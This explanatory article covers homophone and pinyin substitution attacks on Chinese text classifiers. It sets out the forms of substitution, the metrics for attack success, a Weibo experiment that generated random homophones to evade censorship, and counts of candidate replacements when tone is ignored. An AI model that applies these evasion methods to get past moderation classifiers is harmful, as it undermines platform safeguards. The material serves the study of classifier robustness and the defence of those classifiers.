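# Homophone and pinyin substitution attacks on Chinese text classifiers

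## How is Chinese writing tied to sound, and what does a text classifier see?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "positive" or "negative". Online platforms run classifiers over far more posts, reviews and advertisements than their staff could read. A homophone or pinyin substitution attack is an attempt to change the label of a Chinese text by respelling it. The writer replaces a character with one that sounds the same or nearly the same, or with its sound spelled out in Latin letters (pinyin). For example, 博彩 (bócǎi, "gambling") can become 菠菜 (bōcài, "spinach"). A Chinese reader who sees 菠菜 in an advertisement about betting odds will usually guess that it means gambling, but a classifier may well give the altered advertisement a different label.

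### Characters, syllables and pinyin

A Chinese character usually stands for one syllable, and a word typically has two or more characters. Linguists divide a Mandarin syllable into an initial, a final and a tone. The initial is the consonant at the start, though some syllables have none, such as 爱 (ài, "love"). The final is the rest of the syllable, a vowel or vowel group that sometimes ends in n or ng. The tone is the pitch pattern of the whole syllable, and it distinguishes words just as consonants and vowels do. Mandarin has four tones, plus a light or neutral one on some unstressed syllables, so some writers count five.

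Pinyin is the standard spelling of Mandarin syllables in Latin letters. In full pinyin an accent over a vowel marks the tone. In everyday use people often leave the accents off, and characters with different tones then share a spelling:

| Character | Meaning | Initial | Final | Tone | Pinyin with tone | Pinyin without tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 猜 | guess | c | ai | first (high, level) | cāi | cai |
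| 财 | wealth | c | ai | second (rising) | cái | cai |
| 才 | talent | c | ai | second (rising) | cái | cai |
| 彩 | colour | c | ai | third (low, dipping) | cǎi | cai |
| 菜 | vegetable | c | ai | fourth (falling) | cài | cai |

Of these five, only 财 and 才 are strict homophones, with the same syllable and tone. The second characters of "gambling" and "spinach", 彩 and 菜, share a syllable but differ in tone.

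Going from character to sound is easier. Most characters have a single reading, though a few, called polyphonic characters, have two or more depending on the word. For example, 行 is pronounced xíng in 行人 (xíngrén, "pedestrian") and háng in 银行 (yínháng, "bank"). However, characters do not spell out their sounds. In *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) contrast Chinese with Spanish and Finnish, where each letter stands for roughly one sound. They conclude that a program can use the pronunciation of Chinese only if someone encodes it explicitly.

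### Typing by sound

Chinese has more than 20,000 characters and a Latin keyboard has 26 letter keys, so most people type in pinyin and let software convert it to characters. Zhang, Wei and Zhao (2017), in *Tracing a Loose Wordhood for Chinese Input Method Engine*, use Beijing as an example. The user types "beijing", without tones, and picks from a list of words with that spelling, including 北京 (Běijīng, the city) and 背景 (bèijǐng, "background"). Typing the whole word narrows the choices considerably, because bei and jing each match dozens of characters on their own. Current software also ranks the list by what the user has already written, and different products order the same candidates differently.

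A typical mistake when typing quickly with pinyin input is to enter a real character that has the right sound but is the wrong one. For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to retype sentences from existing Chinese test sets at about 40 characters a minute without correcting errors. The researchers then examined 240 of the inputs, from six annotators. In 56% of the errors, the annotator had typed the correct pinyin but picked the wrong word from the list, and in the other 44% the pinyin itself was wrong. One annotator who meant 里程 (lǐchéng, "mileage") selected 历程 (lìchéng, "course" or "process"). Annotators also typed only an abbreviated spelling in 31% of cases. The letters yjl, meant for 要尽力 (yào jìnlì, "must do one's best"), produced 药剂量 (yào jìliàng, "dose of medicine"). The time pressure and the ban on corrections presumably increased the number of errors, so the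 study is better evidence of the kinds of typing errors people make than of how often they make them.

Mistakes in real posts look much the same. For *CSCD-NS*, Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022) collected 40,000 sentences from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and had native speakers mark and correct the errors. Over 97% of the wrong characters or words sounded the same as the right ones or differed by one letter in pinyin, as yin and ying do. A typical case is 不在 (bù zài, "not at") in place of 不再 (bù zài, "no longer"). In about half of the errors, the wrong word was a valid Chinese word, roughly double the average share in three older collections of errors by learners of Chinese. Hu and colleagues attribute this to input software, which tends to suggest real words that fit the context.

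Similar shape also causes errors, but less often than similar sound. *Chinese Spelling Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 analysis that linked 83% of errors to similar sound and 48% to similar shape. The figures add up to more than 100% because some pairs of characters are similar in both ways. Because same-sound errors are so common, a deliberate same-sound substitution can look exactly like a typing mistake, and a platform that treated every wrong character as a sign of evasion would flag many people who had only mistyped.

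### From characters to numbers

A classifier operates on numbers, so text must first be converted into them. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025), a study of how this conversion affects language models, describes the usual steps. A tokenizer splits the text into units called tokens, and a fixed vocabulary gives each token an integer ID. The model uses the ID to look up a vector, or list of numbers, in a table, and this vector represents the token from then on. The numbers in the table start out more or less arbitrary, and training adjusts them, along with the rest of the model, until the outputs fit the training data.

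The embedding table in a widely used Chinese model has 21,128 rows, covering Chinese characters, English tokens, emoji and some special symbols. Each row holds 768 numbers, which makes about 16 million in all (Yang, 2019, *BERT Meets Chinese Word Segmentation*). A character's ID is only its row number, so the IDs of 不 and 部 don't show that both are pronounced bù.

Further layers of the model combine the vectors of the whole text and produce one score for each possible label. A final step rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The classifier then returns the label with the highest score, often together with that score, which researchers call the confidence. For a review, it might return "negative, 0.99", leaving 0.01 for "positive". Confidence can be as high as 0.99 even when the label is wrong, and attacks on classifiers produce many such cases.

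Some classifiers split Chinese text into words and others into characters. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a word-based model needs a separate program, called a segmenter, to find the word boundaries. A character-based model skips that step and gives every character its own vector. Meng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Is Word Segmentation Necessary for Deep Learning of Chinese Representations?*, compared the two designs and pointed to several weaknesses of the word-based one. The first is that experts disagree about what a word is. One widely used standard divides the sentence 姚明进入总决赛 ("Yao Ming reaches the final") into three words, and another divides it into five. Another weakness is that many words are rare. In a standard collection of Chinese text that a segmenter had divided into 615,194 words, Meng and colleagues counted 50,266 different words, nearly half of which occurred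 only once. A model learns little about a word from a single occurrence, and it has no vector for a word outside its vocabulary.

In tests comparing character-based and word-based models, the character-based models did better on most tasks. The margins in text classification were small, such as 78.76% against 78.40% accuracy on restaurant reviews, and the word-based model was slightly ahead on one set of news articles. Published attacks have targeted both designs. The difference between them matters under attack because a single wrong character can turn a familiar word into a string that was not in a word-based model's training data, and can also change where the segmenter places word boundaries around it.

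Two families of model recur in this research, BERT and large language models. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Developers then add a small classifying layer and train the model further on labelled examples. The standard Chinese version of BERT is character-based. Large language models, the bigger networks behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next token, and a user can turn one into a classifier by asking it for a label. Their tokenizers are usually based on frequency, so a common Chinese word may be a single token, while a rare character may be split into several.

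### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only a little, so that a model gets it wrong. The model under attack is the victim model. Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, state the condition for text formally. Write F for the victim model and x for a text that F labels correctly. The attacker looks for an altered text x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ F(x),

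subject to constraints that keep x′ fluent and close to x in meaning. Without the constraints the task would be trivial, since anybody can turn a negative review into a positive one by writing a positive review. They are also the hard part to verify. A program can check in an instant whether the label changed, while the question of whether the meaning survived ultimately needs human readers.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. *Argot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines a black-box attack as one where the attacker has no knowledge of the model's design, training data or internal numbers. The attacker can only submit texts and read the label and its confidence. A white-box attack uses the model's internals. The black-box setting is closer to what an outsider faces with a commercial service, although someone posting to a forum often learns only whether the post went up.

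Researchers judge an attack mainly by two rates. One is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attack changes. If a victim model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and the attack flips 63 of those 90 labels, the success rate is 63/90, or 70%. The ten reviews the model had already mislabeled are not counted.

The perturbation rate is the share of a text that the attack changed. If an attack altered 3 characters in a 20-character review and 5 in a 50-character review, the rates are 15% and 10%, and the average is 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues calculate it this way, over successful attacks only. Counting words instead of characters would give a different figure for the same edits. If the 20-character review contains 12 words and the three altered characters fall in three different words, its rate is 25%. Perturbation rates from two papers are therefore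 comparable only if both papers count the same unit. The success rate means little without the perturbation rate, because succeeding is much easier when an attack may rewrite half of a text than when it may change only one word.

Liu and colleagues reproduce a shopping review that illustrates these terms. The original reads 不好，有味非常刺鼻，而且还慢！ The customer complains that the product is not good, has a pungent smell and was slow to arrive. The victim model, a BERT sentiment classifier, labelled the review negative with 99% confidence. The attack replaced 不 (bù, "not") with 部 (bù, "department"). It also replaced the first character of 刺鼻 (cìbí, "pungent") with 词 (cí, "word"), which differs from the original in tone. The model labelled the altered review positive with 89% confidence. The attack changed 2 of the 12 characters, not counting punctuation, which is a perturbation rate of about 17%.

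This example combines both edits, so it can't show how much of the change came from replacing 不. However, Liu and colleagues report that replacing 不 with a character of similar sound or shape often turns a negative label positive in their experiments. In 不好 ("not good"), 不 is the only negation, and the remaining character, 好, means "good". The altered review still begins with bù hǎo when read aloud, but the model's input now begins with the ID for 部, which leads to a different row of the table and a different set of 768 numbers.

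## What forms do the substitutions take, and where do they come from?

In the simplest substitution, a writer replaces a character with one that is pronounced the same, such as 部 for 不. Writers also use similar-sounding characters, Latin letters, and digits, and sometimes combine several of these in one phrase.

### The forms one by one

A strict homophone replaces a word without changing how the sentence sounds. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) quotes the online comment 我不李姐, literally "I not Sister Li", whose writer meant 我不理解 ("I don't understand"). Both 李姐 and 理解 are pronounced lǐjiě, so anyone who reads the comment aloud hears the intended word.

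A near-homophone differs from the original word in tone, or in a consonant or ending. For example, 菠菜 ("spinach") differs from 博彩 ("gambling") in tone. In 2022 some users wrote 荷兰 (Hélán, "the Netherlands") in place of 河南 (Hénán), a province in central China. The two names have the same tones and differ in only one consonant. Speakers of some dialects do not distinguish n from l, so the names sound almost the same to them.

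Writers can also replace a character with a spelling of its sound. In full pinyin, usually written without tone marks, 色情 (sèqíng, "pornography") becomes se qing. Some spellings are looser, such as the English word "eye" for 爱 (ài, "love") in one comment from Guo and colleagues' collection.

An initials abbreviation keeps only the first letter of each syllable, as in gwy for 公务员 (gōngwùyuán, "civil servant"). It is quick to type, but many words share the same initials. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026), a study of video captions, gives the example s人, which could stand for 死人 (sǐrén, "dead person") or 杀人 (shārén, "to kill someone").

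A digit can replace a word when its name sounds similar. The digit 4 is sì, close to 死 (sǐ, "to die"), and 88 (bā bā) stands for 拜拜 (báibái, "bye-bye"). There are only ten digits, so this form covers few syllables. Other digit codes don't depend on sound, so converting them to pinyin would not help a program. Users write 535, for "May 35th", to mean 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Weibo bans sound-alike expressions used to evade censorship of banned words*. May has 31 days, so a 35th would fall on 4 June.

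The last form mixes substitutions, as in 1个鸡会 for 一个机会 (yí gè jīhuì, "a chance"), where a digit replaces 一 ("one") and 鸡 (jī, "chicken") replaces 机. A writer may also disguise only part of a word. Zhao found captions with 精L for 精灵 (jīnglíng, "elf") and 麻y for 麻药 (máyào, "anaesthetic").

### Two samples of real use

Researchers have often used programs to disguise text. For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took existing online comments and replaced 30% of the characters in each with homophones from a dictionary. Guo and colleagues argue that such rules produce simple, predictable substitutions, so they collected comments from RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social media platform, in which users had made the substitutions themselves. Their final set has 500 comments, each with at least one replacement based on sound.

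The replacements are sorted into four categories by what appears on the screen. Strict homophones and near-homophones share one category, and full pinyin and initials share another. The "mixed" category is for comments that combine at least two of the other three.

| Category | Mild example | Offensive | Not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 李姐 for 理解 | 169 | 183 | 352 |
| Letter | eye for 爱 | 50 | 37 | 87 |
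| Number | 88 for 拜拜 | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| Mixed | 1个鸡会 for 一个机会 | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| All | | 250 | 250 | 500 |

Character replacements make up 70% of the set and letters 17%, but these shares do not measure how common each form is on RedNote. The researchers searched by hand for comments that fitted the four categories, discarded those that were unclear out of context, and then chose the final 500 to balance offensive and inoffensive comments. Any form that is hard to notice, or hard to understand without the surrounding conversation, is probably underrepresented.

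Zhao's study is much larger but covers a narrow genre. It examines 200,913 videos that retell film plots, from 96 YouTube channels. Most of the creators also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In these videos the narrator says a word normally while the caption shows it in disguised form, which makes the original easier to recover. Zhao extracted the captions with software, had the language model GPT-4o propose altered words, and checked the proposals by hand. The resulting list has 2,067 disguised terms. About 80% of the creators altered words.

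Zhao counted only replacements with Latin letters, so the study misses homophone characters and understates how often creators alter their captions. But Zhao chose the film genre partly because its plots contain a lot of violence and crime, so the 80% figure can't be applied to cookery or pet videos.

### Keyword lists and river crabs

Punning on sound is much older than the internet. Families serve fish, 鱼 (yú), at Lunar New Year because the word sounds like 余 (yú, "abundance"), as PEN International notes in *China* (2024). People came to use homophones as a disguise online largely in response to keyword censorship. Chinese platforms check posts against lists of banned words, and a homophone written in different characters does not match.

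The best-known substitution is 河蟹 (héxiè, "river crab") for 和谐 (héxié, "harmony"). The two are near-homophones that differ only in the tone of the second syllable. The Communist Party began to promote the slogan "harmonious society" in 2004, and internet users came to say that a censored post had been "harmonised". They then replaced "harmony" with "river crab".

The Netherlands (Helan in Chinese) came to stand for Henan in a similar way. In July 2022, bank customers in the province were protesting because they could not access their deposits, and censors were blocking much of the discussion. Users who had started writing "Netherlands" then began calling Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, "Amsterdam" and the deposits "tulips", according to What's on Weibo's *Weibo Vows to Crack Down on Homophones and ‘Misspelled’ Words*. A program that matches on sound could link Helan to Henan but not tulips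 to deposits, because that link depends on meaning.

Platforms add popular substitutes to their blocklists, so users need new spellings. This is one reason the vocabulary keeps changing. What's on Weibo cites a 2014 count of 64 blocked terms related to Tiananmen, including liu四, a half-pinyin spelling of 六四 (liùsì, "six four", for 4 June). Zhao also describes coded words spreading from a few dissenting users to routine posts that have little to do with politics.

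### Random homophones on Weibo

A fixed substitute such as "river crab" is easy to ban. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, tested a program that picks a different substitute each time. They began with 4,441 posts that Weibo had censored. Weibo does not publish its banned keywords, so they inferred 422, mainly by finding character strings that were much more typical of the censored posts than of 11.7 million ordinary ones.

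For each character of a keyword, the program lists all characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tone. It gives each of these a percentile, p, for how common it is among characters with that syllable. It then combines them into possible replacements for the whole keyword, c₁c₂…cₙ, and scores each one by adding up the percentiles:

score = p(c₁) + p(c₂) + … + p(cₙ)

The program removes the original keyword, keeps the 20 replacements with the highest scores and picks one at random. For 政府 (zhèngfǔ, "government"), it would draw the first character from those pronounced zheng and the second from those pronounced fu. Favouring common characters makes the result easier to read and more likely to appear in innocent posts. Many results are not real words, because the program does not check them against a dictionary. For keywords of four or five characters, it uses only part of the replacement, because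 strings that long are rare in ordinary text and Weibo could have banned all their homophones while blocking few innocent posts.

The researchers took 608 of the censored posts, made a disguised copy of each and posted both versions from 12 new accounts. For 48 hours after each post went up, they checked every minute whether it was still visible.

| Outcome | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
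| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually within 48 hours | 31 | 177 |
| No longer visible after 48 hours, for any reason | 226 | 239 |
| Average life of individually removed posts | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which disguised posts lasted three times as long. However, that row covers only posts that Weibo removed one by one, including just 31 originals. Another 195 originals and 62 disguised posts disappeared in other ways, including through account closures. Weibo blocked or froze six of the 12 accounts during the experiment. By the end, about 41% of the posts that had become visible in each group were gone.

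The evidence that the disguise helped posts past the first check is weaker than the threefold difference suggests. Nearly 95% of the disguised posts became visible, compared with 91% of the originals. The difference is statistically significant but small, partly because so many originals got through. Weibo had censored all of these texts before, yet more than half of the originals were still up after 48 hours. The researchers suggest that Weibo was more lenient because the new accounts had no followers and many of the posts concerned old news. The substitution seems to have gained some posts only a few hours, though that can matter for news that spreads quickly.

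To test whether people could understand the disguised posts, the researchers hired 22 Chinese speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three of them read each of the 608 posts, and they reported difficulty in only 52 of the 1,824 readings. For 605 of the posts, at least two of the three readers had no trouble.

Their guesses at the original words were much less complete. They recovered all the original keywords in 30% of the readings and at least half in 60%, even though they had been told to expect homophones and partial matches were accepted. Presumably many readers followed the gist of a post without working out every word. The test was harder than real life in one respect, since the posts were old and the readers did not follow the people who wrote them.

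Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues also estimated how many ordinary posts Weibo would catch by mistake if it banned the homophones. On average, each generated homophone also appeared in 5,510 of the 11.7 million ordinary posts. At 100 million posts a day, that would be about 47,000 false matches daily, which would take a person reading 50 posts a minute more than 15 hours to review. For all 422 keywords, the total is nearly 20 million posts a day, a fifth of the platform's traffic. This total is rough because a post that matches several keywords is counted several times. The estimate also applies only to a filter that blocks a string wherever it appears. A trained classifier can in principle use the rest of the post to distinguish spinach in a recipe from spinach in a betting advertisement.

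A program generated every homophone in this experiment, so the results offer no evidence about which forms people prefer. Guo and colleagues nevertheless cite the study for the claim that users evade moderation mainly with near-homophones, which may well be true.

### Rules against homophones and misspellings

On 13 July 2022, the same week as the Henan discussions, Weibo announced a campaign against homophones, character variants and other "misspelled" words. According to What's on Weibo's translation, the platform said it would search for and remove harmful information spread in this way, refine its "keyword identification model", and encourage users to write standard characters. It also asked users to report violations. Weibo did not explain how the improved model would work.

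Douyin and the video site Bilibili also published language rules that July, as the Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 (2023) later reported.

Two years later, on 11 October 2024, the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a campaign on online language with the Ministry of Education. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the notice in Chinese and English. The notice covers distortion of the sound, form and meaning of words, invented slang and "bad memes", and the overuse of obscure expressions. The regulator focused on the most visible parts of websites, such as trending lists and home pages, and gave children's healthy development as a main reason.

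Weibo's notice concerned homophones used to spread harmful information. The 2024 campaign is broader and treats irregular language as a problem in itself. In a separate notice that month, the education ministry told schools to steer teachers and pupils away from improper use of homophone characters in formal writing and public settings. The newspaper article *烂梗“侵”校园，如何管？* (2025), on bad memes in schools, describes both measures and adds that Douyin issued its own notice on online slang and bad memes in June 2025. A revised law on standard spoken and written Chinese has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the education ministry (教育部, 2026).

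PEN International, a writers' organisation, called the 2024 campaign a further restriction on free expression. Many Weibo users blamed the censors for the habit of writing in homophones and abbreviations. In comments reported by China Digital Times, users said platforms block so many words that people have no other choice.

### Evasion, play and error

The string 李姐 alone doesn't show whether the writer was trying to get past a filter, making a joke, or mistyping 理解.

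Creators sometimes disguise harmless words, or words that no filter actually blocks. Those in Zhao's study often disguised words for violence and crime, but they also disguised superlatives such as "first" and "most", probably because Chinese advertising law prohibits absolute claims. Zhao argues that creators respond to what they believe a platform moderates, and that they keep altering words whatever the platform tells them. The evidence on motives is indirect, because Zhao inferred the creators' concerns by running the altered words through two commercial tools that flag sensitive text.

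People can also make the same kinds of substitution for fun, without trying to hide anything. *方言的網絡傳播* (張 and 劉, 2024), a study of dialect words written in pinyin, counted 5,395 uses of jio on Weibo in the first 15 days of November 2022. Jio stands for 脚 (jiǎo, "foot") and imitates the Sichuan pronunciation. The spelling caught on through a joke about soaking one's feet, and people kept using it because it sounds cute. Standard Mandarin has no syllable jio, so a program that accepts only standard pinyin would not recognise it.

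The rest are typing errors, such as 不在 for 不再, but the three causes can overlap. "River crab" was both a disguise and a joke about censorship, and the political analyst Wu Zuolai told Radio Free Asia that such wordplay makes people laugh. Some writers use error as an excuse. When Weibo announced its campaign against misspelled words, some users replied that they would keep misspelling words because they were too poorly educated to know the right characters.

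Guo and colleagues conclude that substitutions in the offensive comments in their dataset are often meant to evade moderation, while those in the inoffensive comments typically come from play or typing errors. Their annotators labelled the form of each substitution and whether the comment was offensive, but not the writer's motive. A writer may also make a substitution in an insult because they enjoy the pun, or in a harmless comment because they fear a filter would catch the original word.

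Unusual spelling is therefore weak evidence of harm. Changing 李姐 ("Sister Li") back to 理解 ("understand") before classifying the text avoids having to guess the writer's motive, but the change is wrong if the post is about a woman called Sister Li.

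## Why does ignoring tone give an attacker so many candidates?

The program that disguised Weibo posts chose replacements from all characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tone. This rule, called tone-free matching, determines the candidate set, which is all the replacements an attack can use for one character or word. Ignoring tone makes each class of matching characters about three times as large on average, and the effect multiplies with each additional character in the text.

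### Counting syllables and characters

Mandarin has few syllables for the number of characters it uses. Duanmu and Dong, in *Homophone Density and Word Length in Chinese*, put the total at about 400 without tone and 1,300 with it. Around AD 600 the language had more than 3,000, counting tones, but many have since merged. Huff (2017), in *A Study of Mandarin Homophony*, gives a slightly lower modern total of 1,255, compared with about 9,000 in English.

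The Chinese government's standard list of 2013 has 8,105 characters, according to WordDisk's *Table of General Standard Chinese Characters*. Dividing by the number of syllables gives the average size of a class of characters that sound the same:

- without tone: 8,105 / 400 ≈ 20
- with tone: 8,105 / 1,300 ≈ 6

A class includes the original character, so the average class offers 19 replacements without tone and 5 with it.

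Ignoring tone makes classes less than four times as large on average, because many syllables do not occur in all four of Mandarin's main tones. Huff cites an inventory of 402 syllables, of which 178 occur in four tones, 130 in three, 59 in two and 35 in only one, an average of about 3.1 tones per syllable.

### Why most characters are in large classes

These averages understate the choice that an attacker usually has. Imagine a language with two syllables, one written with a single character and the other with nine. The average class has five characters, but nine of the ten characters belong to the class of nine. Averaged over characters instead of classes, the class size is (1 × 1 + 9 × 9) / 10 = 8.2. In general, if the classes have sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, the average over characters is

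(s₁² + s₂² + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …).

This exceeds the simple average whenever the classes differ in size, and in Mandarin they differ enormously. Among the 3,483 common characters in Huff's homophone count, 54 are pronounced ji: 20 in the first tone, 14 in the second, 3 in the third and 17 in the fourth. Other syllables, such as yi and shi, also have very many characters. But 33 tone-free syllables have only one common character each, such as miu, with 谬 (miù, "absurd").

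An attacker who wants to disguise 机 (jī, "machine") has 19 common replacements with the same tone and 53 if tone is ignored, while 谬 has none in either case.

With tone, the average class in Huff's count has 3.2 characters. Applying the formula above to Huff's distribution of class sizes gives an average over characters of 5.8. Without tone, the average class has 8.7 characters, and the average over characters is at least 11, based on Huff's totals.

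Ignoring tone gives an attacker the most extra candidates for syllables that already have many homophones. Syllables that occur in all four tones average 3.6 common characters per tone, compared with 2.1 for syllables that occur in only one. More than half of the common characters belong to syllables with all four tones, which have about 14 common characters each when tone is ignored.

### From one word to a whole text

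The word 博彩 (bócǎi, "gambling") shows how the choices combine. The table lists some common characters for each of its syllables, and a full dictionary would add more.

| Syllable | First tone | Second tone | Third tone | Fourth tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bo | 波 播 玻 菠 | 博 伯 脖 搏 | 跛 | | 9 |
| cai | 猜 | 才 财 材 裁 | 彩 采 踩 睬 | 菜 蔡 | 11 |

If the program must keep both tones, it can combine four characters for bó with four for cǎi, which makes 16 combinations, or 15 without the original. One of them is a real word, 博采 (bócǎi, "to gather widely"). If the program ignores tone, there are 9 × 11 = 99 combinations, or 98 without the original.

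The familiar substitute 菠菜 (bōcài, "spinach") appears only in the larger set because it differs from 博彩 in the tone of both syllables. In *RoChBert*, a method for making BERT classifiers harder to fool, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) use this pair to illustrate an attack. They describe the two words as having the same pronunciation, which is true only if tone is ignored.

For a longer text, let c be the number of characters in each class and n the number of characters that the attacker may replace. Each position has c options, including the original, so there are cⁿ possible texts. One of them is the unaltered text, which leaves

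cⁿ − 1

altered ones. With ten replaceable characters, that makes 20¹⁰ − 1, or about 10 trillion, without tone. With tone it is 6¹⁰ − 1, or about 60 million. Ignoring tone therefore multiplies the number of altered texts by about 170,000, although it only roughly triples the choice at each position.

Real classes vary in size, so an exact count would multiply the individual class sizes. A character like 机 multiplies the total many times over, while one like 谬 doesn't increase it.

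The 10 trillion figure is also a little misleading, because nearly all of those texts replace most of the ten characters, and many would be very hard to read. An attack that changes only a few characters has far fewer options:

| Characters changed, out of 10 | Altered texts without tone | Altered texts with tone |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 190 | 50 |
| at most 2 | 16,435 | 1,175 |
| any number | about 10¹³ | about 6 × 10⁷ |

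In the middle row, there are 45 ways to choose two positions. Without tone, each pair of positions allows 19 × 19 combinations, which gives 16,245 texts. Adding the 190 single changes brings the total to 16,435. That is still many candidates for a short comment, and an attacker does not have to try them all, because the classifier's responses can be used to decide which changes to keep.

### Similar consonants and endings

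Many programs also match syllables that are merely similar. For the Argot attack, Zhang and colleagues allowed swaps between z and zh, c and ch, and s and sh at the start of a syllable, and between an and ang, en and eng, and in and ing at the end. Many speakers of regional varieties confuse these sounds, so readers are used to the resulting typing errors.

*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rules to find and undo substitutions. It links characters with the same tone-free pinyin, then adds pairs that differ by z/zh, c/ch, s/sh, n/l or a final n/ng. Examples are 山 (shān, "mountain") with 三 (sān, "three"), and 男 (nán, "male") with 蓝 (lán, "blue"). The n/l rule, which Argot's list does not include, connects Henan with Helan ("the Netherlands").

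Such a rule adds more characters for some syllables than for others. For 博彩, none of these rules affects bo, and cai gains only the characters for chai. Huff found just two common ones, 拆 (chāi, "to tear") and 柴 (chái, "firewood"), so the 98 altered words in the example become 9 × 13 − 1 = 116. The effect on san can be much larger. If a program may change both the consonant and the ending at once, san, sang, shan and shang become interchangeable, and their four classes merge into one. If each class had 20 characters, the merged class would have 80.

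A wider matching rule connects more unrelated words. Ma and colleagues give the example of 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") and 杠精 (gàngjīng, a person who argues for the sake of arguing). Both syllables differ in tone, and the first also differs in its ending. An attacker gains another possible substitute from this match, but a defender who applies the same rule gets a false match.

A substitution can also be less convincing to a reader who pronounces the characters in Cantonese. Cantonese distinguishes about 1,800 syllables counting tone, according to Duanmu and Dong, so some characters that sound the same in Mandarin sound different in Cantonese.

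### Characters with several readings

Polyphonic characters also widen the set, because a character with two readings can belong to two classes. About 12% of the common characters in Huff's count have more than one reading. In 212 cases the readings differ only in tone, which makes no difference to tone-free matching because the letters are the same. For example, 发 is fā when it means "to send out" and fà when it means "hair".

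The roughly 200 other polyphonic characters do make a difference. One is 乐, pronounced lè in 快乐 (kuàilè, "happy") and yuè in 音乐 (yīnyuè, "music"). Ma and colleagues link two characters if any of their readings match, so 乐 is linked to the characters pronounced le and to those pronounced yue.

Matching single characters by sound produces errors as well as candidates, because some characters have more than one pronunciation. Replacing 乐 with 月 (yuè, "moon") works in 音乐 (yīnyuè, "music"), because 音月 sounds the same. In 快乐 (kuàilè, "happy"), the same replacement gives 快月 (kuàiyuè), which sounds different. A program can avoid this mistake by first looking up the pronunciation of the whole word, but a table that links single characters does not contain it.

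The replacement can also be polyphonic. If a program replaces 形 (xíng, "shape") with 行, a reader may pronounce the new character háng.

### Rare characters, real words and limits on the attack

Many of the 8,105 characters are poor replacements because few readers know them. The official list has three tiers: 3,500 frequently used characters, 3,000 less frequent ones, and the rest, which appear mainly in names and technical terms. With only the first tier, the average homophone class shrinks from 20 characters to about 9 when tone is ignored, and from 6 to about 3 when it is considered.

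Huff's selection supports a limit of about this size. Huff started with a collection of about 200 million characters of written Chinese and removed every character that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, then 41 more that an educated native speaker did not know. The remaining 3,483 made up 99.5% of the text.

For ten replaceable characters, a class size of 9 gives about 3.5 billion altered texts if the attacker ignores tone, and a class size of 3 gives 59,048 if the attacker matches it. Restricting the attacker to familiar characters thus removes more than 99.9% of the 10 trillion texts, but ignoring tone still gives about 59,000 times as many texts as matching it.

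An attacker has far fewer candidates if the replacement must be a real word. Without tone, two syllables can combine in 400 × 400 = 160,000 ways, and Duanmu and Dong counted 42,163 ordinary two-syllable entries in a large Chinese dictionary. That is about one entry for every four possible spellings, though some spellings have several words and many have none. With an average class size of 20, a two-character word has 399 possible replacement strings, but typically only a few are real words. For 博彩 ("gambling"), 菠菜 ("spinach") is a real word, but most of the other strings are nonsense, such as 脖踩, literally "neck tread".

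A wrong tone does not seem to make a candidate useless. In one of Huff's experiments, participants saw a syllable in pinyin with its tone, then a character, and decided whether the two matched. They were slower to reject characters with the wrong tone than characters with the wrong consonants or vowels. However, the experiment used single characters, while a reader of a real post also has the surrounding words.

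Researchers often add their own limits. Liu and colleagues drew replacements at random from characters with the same Latin spelling, but did not let the attack change stop words (very common words that carry little meaning) or alter the same word twice. These two rules reduce the number of positions the attack can change. They also discarded an altered text if a separate language model scored its similarity to the original at 0.9 or below, which removes candidates that change the apparent meaning too much.

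In their tests of RoChBert, Zhang and colleagues allowed at most 40 candidates per word, counting both those that look similar and those that sound similar. This is about a tenth of the 399 strings that sound alone would allow for an average two-character word. Because the cap applies to each word separately, a text with ten replaceable words still has up to 41¹⁰ − 1 possible alterations, or about 13 million billion. The cap mainly helps when trying each candidate once with the rest of the text unchanged, which takes at most 400 attempts for such a text.

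Limiting the number of changes is more effective. One success rate in the RoChBert tests counts only attacks that change at most 20% of the characters. In a ten-character text, that allows at most two changes, which gives the 16,435 texts calculated earlier.

RoChBert also builds a network of similar characters for its defence, keeping only pairs that pass a similarity threshold. The network has 7,707 characters and 32,894 links based on sound, an average of 8.5 partners per character. Tone-free matching without a threshold would give an average of at least 18. Studies that describe their substitutions as "phonetic" can therefore use very different candidate sets.

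### Initials run the other way

Abbreviating a word to its pinyin initials gives an attacker very little choice. The only abbreviation of 博彩 is bc, although an attacker can vary the capitals or abbreviate just one of the characters.

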